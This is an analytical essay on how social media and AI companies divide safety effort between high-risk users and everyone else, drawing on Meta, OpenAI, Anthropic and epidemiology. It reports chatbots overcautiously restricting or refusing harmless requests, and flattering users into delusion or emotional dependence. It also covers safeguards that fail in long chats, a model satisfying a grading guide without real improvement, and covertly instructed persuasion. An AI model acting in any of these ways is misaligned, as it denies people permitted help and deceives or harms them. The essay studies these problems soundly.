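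Reviewers could easily miss bullying, though. Meta's prevalence figure for bullying includes only cases that reviewers can recognize without a deeper understanding of the context, according to the bullying section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Fairplay cites internal findings that more than 90% of the content users reported as bullying broke no rule, and that half of the most severe cases looked harmless or even positive to the reviewer. A reviewer may not recognize a classmate's joke as cruel, so the prevalence figure may barely reflect the people who are worst affected.

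User reports are also a weak substitute for automated detection. Fairplay cites a Meta estimate that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences, and that only 2% of those who report them get help. An adult who gets a hundred mild insults a week may now have to report them one at a time, because the policy ranks posts by severity and doesn't add up what happens to each person.

Meta's figures don't show whether the trade was worthwhile. Precision and prevalence have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The severity of harm also varies on both sides. A wrongful removal might take down a joke or cut off a small business's main source of income, while an extra view of violence might briefly annoy someone or seriously distress a person with trauma. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people the change affected on each side, and how badly.

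### Spending by country and extra review for the famous

Facebook has also divided protection by country. According to a leaked document that The New York Times reported on in October 2021, Facebook allocated 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North America had about 10% of daily users. If we treat the United States and North America as the same, Facebook budgeted about 60 times as much per user there as elsewhere.

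Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The 87% also covers only one task rather than all safety spending, and it doesn't show that moving the money would have prevented more harm. Still, a gap that large would be hard to justify by need unless misinformation did far more damage per user in the United States.

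Meta's cross-check program protected users according to status, giving posts from prominent accounts extra review before removing them. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Company spokesman Andy Stone accepted that some criticism was fair but said the program existed to enforce the rules accurately on posts that needed more understanding. There is some logic to this, because wrongly removing a post by someone with millions of followers affects many people. But a harmful post from the same account also reaches millions, and under cross-check it could stay online while it waited for review.

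The Journal described a case in which a famous footballer posted nude images of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people could see them before Meta took them down. The extra review that protected the footballer from a mistaken removal also harmed the woman by keeping the images up longer.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined cross-check in 2022. It found that decisions took more than five days on average, and that the program seemed designed more to satisfy business interests than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. The Board recommended hiding posts that appeared to be severe violations while reviewers examined them, so that Meta could keep the second check without leaving victims exposed. Meta says it accepted many of the recommendations and was still working on some of them in 2025. The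 leaked documents and the Board's review show whom cross-check favored, but neither offers a controlled comparison of how much harm it caused or prevented.

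## What have AI companies done for high-risk users, and at what cost to others?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has added protections for teenagers and for people in crisis, and it reports that ChatGPT gives them far fewer bad replies than before. No AI company has shown that fewer people came to harm as a result. Some protections also made chatbots less useful or enjoyable for people who were never in danger, but companies have published little data on this effect.

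### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had historically specified one ideal behavior for all users, and as ChatGPT grew, it began adding protections for users it knew were under 18. Since early 2023, it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions. It had also trained ChatGPT to direct anyone who expressed suicidal intent to professional help.

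OpenAI admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line when someone first spoke of suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This failure would mostly affect the heaviest users.

OpenAI had concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT could overlook other dangers. The company gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by asking questions about it.

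A small team at OpenAI reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning violence against other people, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

In early September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. OpenAI also introduced parental controls that month. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can adjust how ChatGPT responds and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

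### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. The table shows the results OpenAI published later that month.

| Type of conversation | Fewer substandard replies in real traffic | Automated score on hard cases, August to October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
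| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The first two sets of figures compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. All three comparisons show a change in the same direction, and the clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated ones.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, though. On hard cases involving severe symptoms, the automated score implies that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. Clinicians found a drop of 39%, even though OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two tests may have used different conversations. Another likely reason is that OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them both to train the model and to track its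 performance, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in experts' judgment.

OpenAI found that the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on hard mental health conversations, but still better than the August one.

These figures all describe ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. Someone may ignore a well-written suggestion to call a crisis line, or get a poor reply and come to no harm. The traffic figures also lack a starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%.

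The figures also don't show who still gets bad replies. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 bad replies, 80 of them to 80 people in short chats and 20 to two people in very long ones. OpenAI could eliminate 65 of the bad replies in short chats and report a 65% reduction, while the two people in long chats still got all 20 of theirs. OpenAI did work on long conversations, and estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a difficult set of them. It would have to count bad replies per user to find out whether the remaining ones are concentrated among a few people.

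### Protections added in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages. If it estimates that an account may belong to a minor, it limits content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, romantic role-play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. This protects teenagers who gave a false age, but only if the estimate is right.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults that the company launched in May. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI tries to finish the review in under an hour.

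The human check should prevent many false alarms, and users choose in advance who will be alerted. But an hour can be too long in an emergency, and the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name. Optional tools also tend to reach few people, as Instagram's Take a Break did.

A week later the company announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries address a gap in the August 2025 safeguards, which could fail if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another.

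OpenAI tested the May updates on simulated high-risk conversations. In suicide and self-harm cases, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. In cases involving threats to others, it rose by 16% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI again didn't give the starting rates. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone for reasons that person can't see.

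In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which added break reminders and alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also tightened the rules against romantic language and emotional dependence. Common Sense Media's research institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, before the launch, and repeated the same prompts after confirming that its accounts had the new version.

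The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported poor results. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. It reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections had worsened.

OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active, according to AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That might explain why parents received no alerts, but it explains the missed referrals less well, because those depend on what ChatGPT tells the teenager. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though this funding seems more likely to soften its verdict than to harden it.

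### Restrictions on people who were not at risk

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems. He said that new safety tools would let the company relax most of the restrictions, and promised to allow erotica for verified adults. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

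Altman gave no figures for how many people the restrictions had affected or how badly. He also announced the relaxation almost two weeks before OpenAI published the results of its October update, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the new tools justified it.

OpenAI delayed its plan for adult content twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

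Age estimation was supposed to let OpenAI restrict minors without restricting adults. According to a leaked figure, it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, so allowing adult content would have exposed many teenagers to it. Continuing to block the content avoids this but restricts all adults too. Age estimation also burdens the adults it mistakes for minors.

### The disputes over GPT-4o and routing

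The strongest complaints were about GPT-4o, a model many users valued for its warmth. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after they protested. Subscribers complained again in September, when they noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional messages with another model even though they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said it switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

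These users had a reasonable complaint, because they had paid for a particular model and a system they hadn't chosen controlled when they could use it. Routing by message also affects far more people than just those in crisis if the detector reacts to ordinary sadness. But GPT-4o was behind most of the traceable messages in the delusion logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so OpenAI had a good reason not to let it handle every emotional conversation.

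The Decoder notes that human-like conversations attract many users but can be risky for people in crisis. OpenAI also had conflicting commercial interests. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. At ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them described feeling grief. The harm from retiring the model therefore also fell on a small group. That group may have included some of the people OpenAI was trying to protect, since people who depend emotionally on a chatbot have the most to lose when the company changes it.

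### Data on needless caution

A company could measure the burden on other users by counting how often its chatbot refuses a harmless request or treats an untroubled person as fragile. OpenAI's best public evidence on this comes from its test of safety summaries, which found that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries in everyday chats.

This is reassuring about typical conversations, but an overall preference test could miss needless caution toward a few users. A better test would look separately at users the system had flagged by mistake.

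OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides a rough check on whether the October 2025 update made the model less capable. On about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance or rounding, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the mental health training. The model became less likely to produce forbidden content in most of the other categories OpenAI tested, such as harassment and illegal activity, so the update doesn't seem to have protected people in crisis by neglecting other kinds of harm.

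### Protections at other companies

Anthropic's strictest protection is its ban on minors, which avoids the need for a separate teen version of Claude. For adults in crisis, the company uses a targeted measure, a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and prompts Claude's app to display sources of help.

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. It also reported that its models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless messages on these subjects. That figure directly measures needless refusals, but not replies that answer the question in a patronizing or evasive way. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from the company's own tests of replies.

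Google allows teenagers to use Gemini under stricter content rules, and parents can give younger children access through its Family Link service. The model's basic safety training applies to all users. With each new Gemini model, Google publishes automated scores comparing it with an earlier one, including a score for unjustified refusals. Those scores combine many kinds of request, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini responds to someone in crisis. In Liao and colleagues' independent test with invented users in crisis, Gemini did worse than GPT-5.5 but much better than the companion apps.

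Character.AI restricted minors more than OpenAI did. It introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios, and that November it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. For minors the company can identify, the ban removes the product's main risk, along with any benefit they got from these conversations. It does not protect vulnerable adults, including the two invented users for whom companion chatbots performed worst in Liao and colleagues' test.

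Replika, another companion app, had already shown how changing a companion can hurt the people most attached to it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Many adults said their companions had become cold or unrecognizable, and some were so distressed that moderators of a user forum posted crisis resources. In March, the company let existing customers restore the earlier version. Making the change gradually or warning users early might have reduced the distress.

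Neither companion company has matched OpenAI or Anthropic in publishing test results for users in crisis. Liao and colleagues' discouraging results are therefore the most useful evidence on how the companion companies' products respond to these users.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI made many of its changes under legal pressure. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that it was responsible for his death. Other families and users followed, and a California court later grouped many of the cases into one proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because, it said, initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

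In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent.

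No court has ruled on these allegations. All of the incidents may also predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Texas has also sued, according to a newsletter cited in Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026).

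Other chatbot companies face similar pressure. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI earlier in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

The states could win without proving how many people ChatGPT harmed, because their central claim is about what OpenAI told the public. The suits could still produce better evidence on harm if they force OpenAI to release internal research, as the litigation against Meta did.

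### Whether fewer people were harmed

No company has published a comparison of what happened to similar people with and without its protections. Such a comparison is needed to show that the protections reduced harm. A fall in complaints or lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because people may sue years after an injury, and many never sue.

OpenAI could have made this comparison when it gradually introduced ChatGPT for Teens, by randomly choosing which accounts got the new version first and surveying both groups before the rest received it. It could do the same with Trusted Contact by inviting a random selection of adults to sign up, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. Comparing only the people who signed up with those who declined would be misleading, because people with a close friend to name may already be safer.

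ChatGPT has enough users for such a study to detect a modest effect. Suppose 1% of people who show signs of suicidal planning seriously injure themselves within a few months, and a new protection would reduce this to 0.9%. A trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI estimates that roughly eight times that many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning every week.

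Learning what happened to high-risk users would be harder. Many would not answer a survey, and those who had been injured might be the least likely to reply. Linking accounts to hospital records would work better, but users would have to agree to share some of their most private information. An independent research group could hold the linked data so that OpenAI never saw the medical records. Until someone does such a study, the most the evidence can support is that some chatbots respond better than they used to in tests of conversations with people at risk.

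## When does protecting everyone prevent more harm than protecting the few?

Protecting everyone tends to prevent more harm when most cases come from the many people at low risk and a single measure can lower the risk for all of them without doing much harm itself. Epidemiologists worked out this reasoning in the 1980s, and it applies to chatbots with few changes.

### Rose's two strategies

In papers published in 1981 and 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two strategies for preventing disease. A high-risk strategy identifies and protects the people most likely to fall ill. A population strategy lowers everyone's risk, for example by changing what a whole country eats. At a chatbot company, targeted measures follow the high-risk strategy and universal ones follow the population strategy.

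One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome. The rate was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30, 13.1 for those aged 40 to 44 and 34.6 for those aged 45 and over. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over accounted for only 13% of cases, so screening only those mothers would have missed most of them.

Rose also described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure can greatly benefit a population but offer little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it. Some later writers use the term for the arithmetic in the Down's syndrome example. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies it to conditions where most of the burden comes from people at low or moderate risk, such as disease caused by alcohol, where moderate drinkers greatly outnumber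 heavy ones.

According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, the high-risk strategy is easier to support because it focuses on the people who seem most likely to benefit. AI companies may also find it easier to support, because people can identify the victim in a lawsuit but not the users whom a slightly safer model protected.

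Rose also looked beyond high-risk people because comparing individuals can miss a cause they all share. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because patients and healthy people would smoke the same amount. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters all its users, comparing those who become delusional with those who don't will show who is vulnerable but may miss the effect of the flattery. Researchers can detect that effect by comparing different chatbots, as Liao and colleagues did with invented users in crisis.

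### When better prediction favors targeting

Rose compared lowering everyone's cholesterol with treating only people whose cholesterol was high. By the 2000s, doctors could combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into a much better estimate of a person's risk. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) repeated the comparison with this method, using a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults. The table shows its estimates for Canadians aged 20 to 74.

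| Strategy | Share of people treated | Heart disease deaths prevented in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | Everyone | 5,160 |
| Give statins to people with high cholesterol | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

Targeting by overall risk did so well because risk was concentrated in people doctors could identify. More than half the population had less than a 0.1% chance of dying of heart disease within ten years, and they accounted for only 0.5% of expected deaths.

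The statin figures assume every patient takes the drug as prescribed. If only 16% did, treating people at high overall risk would prevent no more deaths than the 2% reduction in everyone's cholesterol. The 2% is also a modest goal, based on what a study of 21 countries had observed over ten years. Other researchers had assumed that a population strategy could cut both cholesterol and blood pressure by 10%, and concluded that it would do more good than statins. Manuel and colleagues thought a 10% fall in cholesterol was optimistic, but they deliberately did not say which strategy was better. According to *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, the choice depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed and how large a reduction is achievable.

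### A numerical comparison

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. Over a year, 1,000 of them face a 10% risk of serious harm and the other 999,000 face a 0.1% risk. The expected number of cases is 100 in the small group and 999 in the large one. A targeted measure that halves the small group's risk prevents 50 cases, while a universal measure that cuts everyone's risk by a tenth prevents about 110.

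The result changes if the large group's risk is lower:

| Risk in the large group | Expected cases, small and large groups | Small group's share of harm | Prevented by targeted measure | Prevented by universal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 and 999 | 9% | 50 | 110 |
| 0.04% | 100 and 400 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.001% | 100 and 10 | 91% | 50 | 11 |

In general, the targeted measure prevents more harm if

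$$s\,t > u$$

where s is the high-risk group's share of all harm, t is the fraction of that group's harm that the targeted measure prevents, and u is the fraction of everyone's harm that the universal measure prevents. With t at 50% and u at 10%, the measures break even when the small group has 20% of the harm.

The 50% figure holds only if the company can find everyone in the small group. If it finds only 45% of them, the average sensitivity of the suicide prediction algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, t falls to 22.5%. Targeting would then prevent more harm than protecting everyone only if the small group had more than 44% of the harm.

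A universal measure can also cause harm, and because it reaches everyone, even a rare side effect can affect many people. If the measure in the example seriously harmed one user in 5,000, it would cause 200 cases while preventing at most 110. In a real trial that Rose described, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year.

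Rose therefore distinguished between removing a harmful exposure, which we can usually presume to be safe, and adding something new, which needs good evidence of safety. Training a chatbot to stop confirming delusions removes an exposure, while having it ask every unhappy user about suicide adds an intervention. Before introducing that intervention, a company should test how it affects people who were never at risk.

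### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 study published in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that Facebook content that was only mildly persuasive had done a lot of harm. They wanted to know which stories had discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. A story had to persuade people and reach many of them to have a large effect, so they measured both.

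MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and language-processing software to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined each predicted effect with the number of people who had seen the link.

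Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. A single *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

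These figures estimate what people intended to do, extrapolated from a survey that showed participants the headlines. People scrolling through Facebook may pay less attention, so the true effects could be much smaller. The ratio of 46 is more reliable than either figure alone, because an exaggeration that applied equally to both kinds of story would cancel out. Moderation may explain part of the gap, if flagging kept false stories from spreading.

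Allen concluded that moderators who look for the most blatant falsehoods may miss the content that does the most harm overall. She suggested that platforms also prioritize reviewing the accounts with the most followers. This seems to conflict with the advice of Budak and colleagues to focus on the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content. Their review appeared within a week of the vaccine study, and Watts co-wrote both papers.

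The two recommendations are compatible because harm can grow with exposure in different ways. A person can decide against a vaccine only once, so 100 views of a discouraging headline probably do more damage if 100 people see it once than if one person sees it 100 times. Extremist videos may instead have little effect until someone has watched many of them. If harm rose with the square of exposure, one person who watched 100 videos would account for as much harm as 10,000 people who watched one each. Budak and colleagues were concerned with violence as well as false beliefs, and a few heavily exposed people can commit a lot of violence.

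### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Small effects on many people are also a concern with AI, since a company could quietly instruct a chatbot to influence all its users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT and similar products.

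The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end each person in one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

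The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to support changing by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that figure alone is not enough to establish that the covert arguments had any effect.

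Part of the difference arose because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had never seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. By the end, 40% still had not seen it mentioned. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

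A small effect on everyone can add up to more than a large effect on a few. By these estimates, covert persuasion of all users would move opinion as much in total as open persuasion of about 9% of them. If a chatbot had 100 million users, a 1-point change would be a million people, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. They also expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Because the chatbot argued against each person's own view, the experiment doesn't directly measure how many votes a company could win by pushing everyone in the same direction.

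Protecting the most exposed users would not have been an obvious improvement here. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. A universal remedy makes more sense because the cause is an instruction that the company can remove for everyone at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect such instructions by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more politicized.

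Risks to mental health can also be widespread. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users and found that risk was common and usually built up over several messages. According to the paper, even a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people discuss their mental health with chatbots.

### The allocation rule

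These cases all fit one rule for dividing a fixed budget. Suppose a safety team sorts the people its product might harm, including those who never use it, into groups. It should choose how much effort e<sub>g</sub> to spend on each group g so as to

$$\min \sum_g w_g\,n_g\,h_g(e_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g e_g \le B$$

Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of people in the group, h<sub>g</sub> is the expected harm per person after the team has spent that effort, and B is the budget. The weight w<sub>g</sub> lets the team count harm to some groups more than harm to others, and choosing the weights is an ethical decision. With equal weights, the rule minimizes total harm.

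If each extra unit of effort on a group prevents less harm than the one before, the best allocation satisfies

$$-w_g\,n_g\,h_g'(e_g) = \lambda$$

for every group that receives effort. The left side is the weighted harm that the last unit of effort prevents in group g, and λ is the same number for all of these groups. If the last week of work prevented 5 units of harm in one group and 2 in another, the team could do better by moving a week from the second group to the first. A group gets nothing if even the first unit of effort there would prevent less than λ.

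A universal measure reduces harm in many groups at once, so the team should add up its effects. If e<sub>0</sub> is the effort spent on universal measures, the condition for it is

$$-\sum_g w_g\,n_g\,\frac{\partial h_g}{\partial e_0} = \lambda$$

The team should subtract any harm the measure causes from the harm it prevents. Some projects, such as a new classifier, prevent no harm until they are finished. The team should judge each of these as a whole, by comparing the harm it would prevent with the harm that the best alternative use of the same time would prevent.

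### Why the top share is not in the rule

The top share measures how much harm a group bears now, but the rule depends on how much of that harm more effort would prevent. Suppose group A bears 90 units of harm and group B bears 10. A week of work would remove 20% of the remaining harm in group B but only 1% in group A, perhaps because the team has already made the easy improvements there. The week would therefore prevent 2 units of harm in group B and 0.9 in group A.

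The first week spent on A would prevent 0.9 units of harm. The first four weeks spent on B would prevent 2, 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02 units, so the team should start with B. A fifth week on B would prevent only 0.82 units, so the team should then spend ten weeks on A before returning to B. With a budget of four weeks, spending all of it on B would prevent 5.9 units and spending all of it on A would prevent 3.5, even though A bears 90% of the harm.

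The top share is still useful, because work on a group with very little harm can't prevent much. If a week of work would remove the same percentage of harm in either group, the team should start with A. But the percentages may differ, so the team has to estimate them to apply the rule.

### What a safety team has to estimate

A team therefore needs to know how much harm each use of its time would prevent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that a company can't check its estimate of an individual's benefit using past data alone, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. A randomized rollout, which OpenAI could have used for ChatGPT for Teens, would at least show the average benefit for each group.

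Imperfect estimates of benefit may be good enough for choosing whom to help. Sharma and Wilder deliberately biased the data from their five trials, for example by removing the treated people who had apparently benefited most. When the original data allowed reliable estimates of benefit, choosing people by the biased estimates still often did more good overall than choosing them by risk. A safety team with only rough evidence about which measures work should therefore use it, unless the estimates are mostly noise.

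The team also must decide whether to improve its detector or help more of the people the detector already flags. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) finds that when resources are very limited and predictions are even slightly informative, helping more people does far more good than predicting better. If most people would benefit, helping two of them is better than working hard to identify the one who would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) also concludes that better prediction is not always the most important improvement.

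The cost of reaching people can reverse this conclusion. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) examines programs that send workers to homes to prevent evictions. Few households face eviction, so untargeted visits waste much of the effort. After accounting for the cost of outreach, the study finds that targeting reaches substantially more households at risk.

Once an AI company has trained a safer model, giving it to another million users adds little to the cost of safety work, which favors protecting everyone. But a trained reviewer can read only so many conversations a day, so it makes sense to save reviewers' time for users who show signs of danger. The company should also count the time a measure takes from users. A reminder that takes each person five seconds a day would take more than a million hours a day across 800 million people.

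### When the few gain most from a universal measure

A universal measure can be the best protection even for the people at highest risk. In the numerical example, cutting everyone's risk by a tenth lowers a high-risk user's risk from 10% to 9% and everyone else's from 0.1% to 0.09%, so the high-risk user gains 100 times as much. A targeted measure that halves the risk would help that user more, but only if the company knows who the user is. If the company could identify one in ten high-risk users, the targeted measure would lower the average risk among high-risk users by 5%, half as much as the universal measure.

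Universal measures are therefore most valuable to high-risk people whom a company can't identify. Inoue makes a similar point about public health, where measures that cover the whole population can particularly benefit hard-to-reach groups. Universal measures also help when the danger comes from a feature everyone uses, such as Instagram's direct messages, or when the victims may never have used the product, such as the women in sexualized images generated by Grok.

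Universal measures work less well for the few when the protection they need would seriously burden everyone else. A company might reasonably have a person review the conversations of someone in an acute crisis, but could not justify doing that for all its users. A milder version that everyone would accept might be too weak to help the person in crisis. Some universal changes could even make things worse for that person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* warns that making a chatbot more empathetic may reduce replies that enable harm but encourage emotional dependence.

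Companies can also use both kinds of measure. In the example with 100 and 999 expected cases, the universal measure prevents about 110 and leaves 90 in the high-risk group. Halving that group's remaining risk prevents another 45, for a total of about 155. The targeted measure alone would have prevented 50, so a team that has already made its product safer for everyone should recalculate what targeting would add.

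## Should severe harm to a few count for more than small harms to many?

Most people think severe harm to a few should sometimes count for more than small harms to many. Philosophers disagree about how much more, and about whether enough small harms can ever outweigh a severe one. A safety team has to take a position because the answer determines the weights in its allocation rule.

Suppose a chatbot company is considering a restriction that would prevent grave injuries to 100 users over the next year but mildly annoy 10 million. The company knows of no less restrictive measure that would prevent the injuries.

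### Adding up the harms

One approach is to add up the harm under each option and choose the option with the smaller total. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) that utilitarians always aim for the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. If a mild annoyance counts as 1 unit of harm, the restriction causes 10 million units, so it is worthwhile only if each injury it prevents counts as more than 100,000 units.

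Converting the annoyance into time makes the harms easier to compare. If the restriction took five minutes of each user's time over the year, users would lose about 95 years in total, or nearly a year for each injury prevented. Many people would consider a grave injury worse than that, so adding up the harms can favor the few. If the restriction took an hour of each user's time, the loss would be more than 11 years per injury prevented, and the answer might change.

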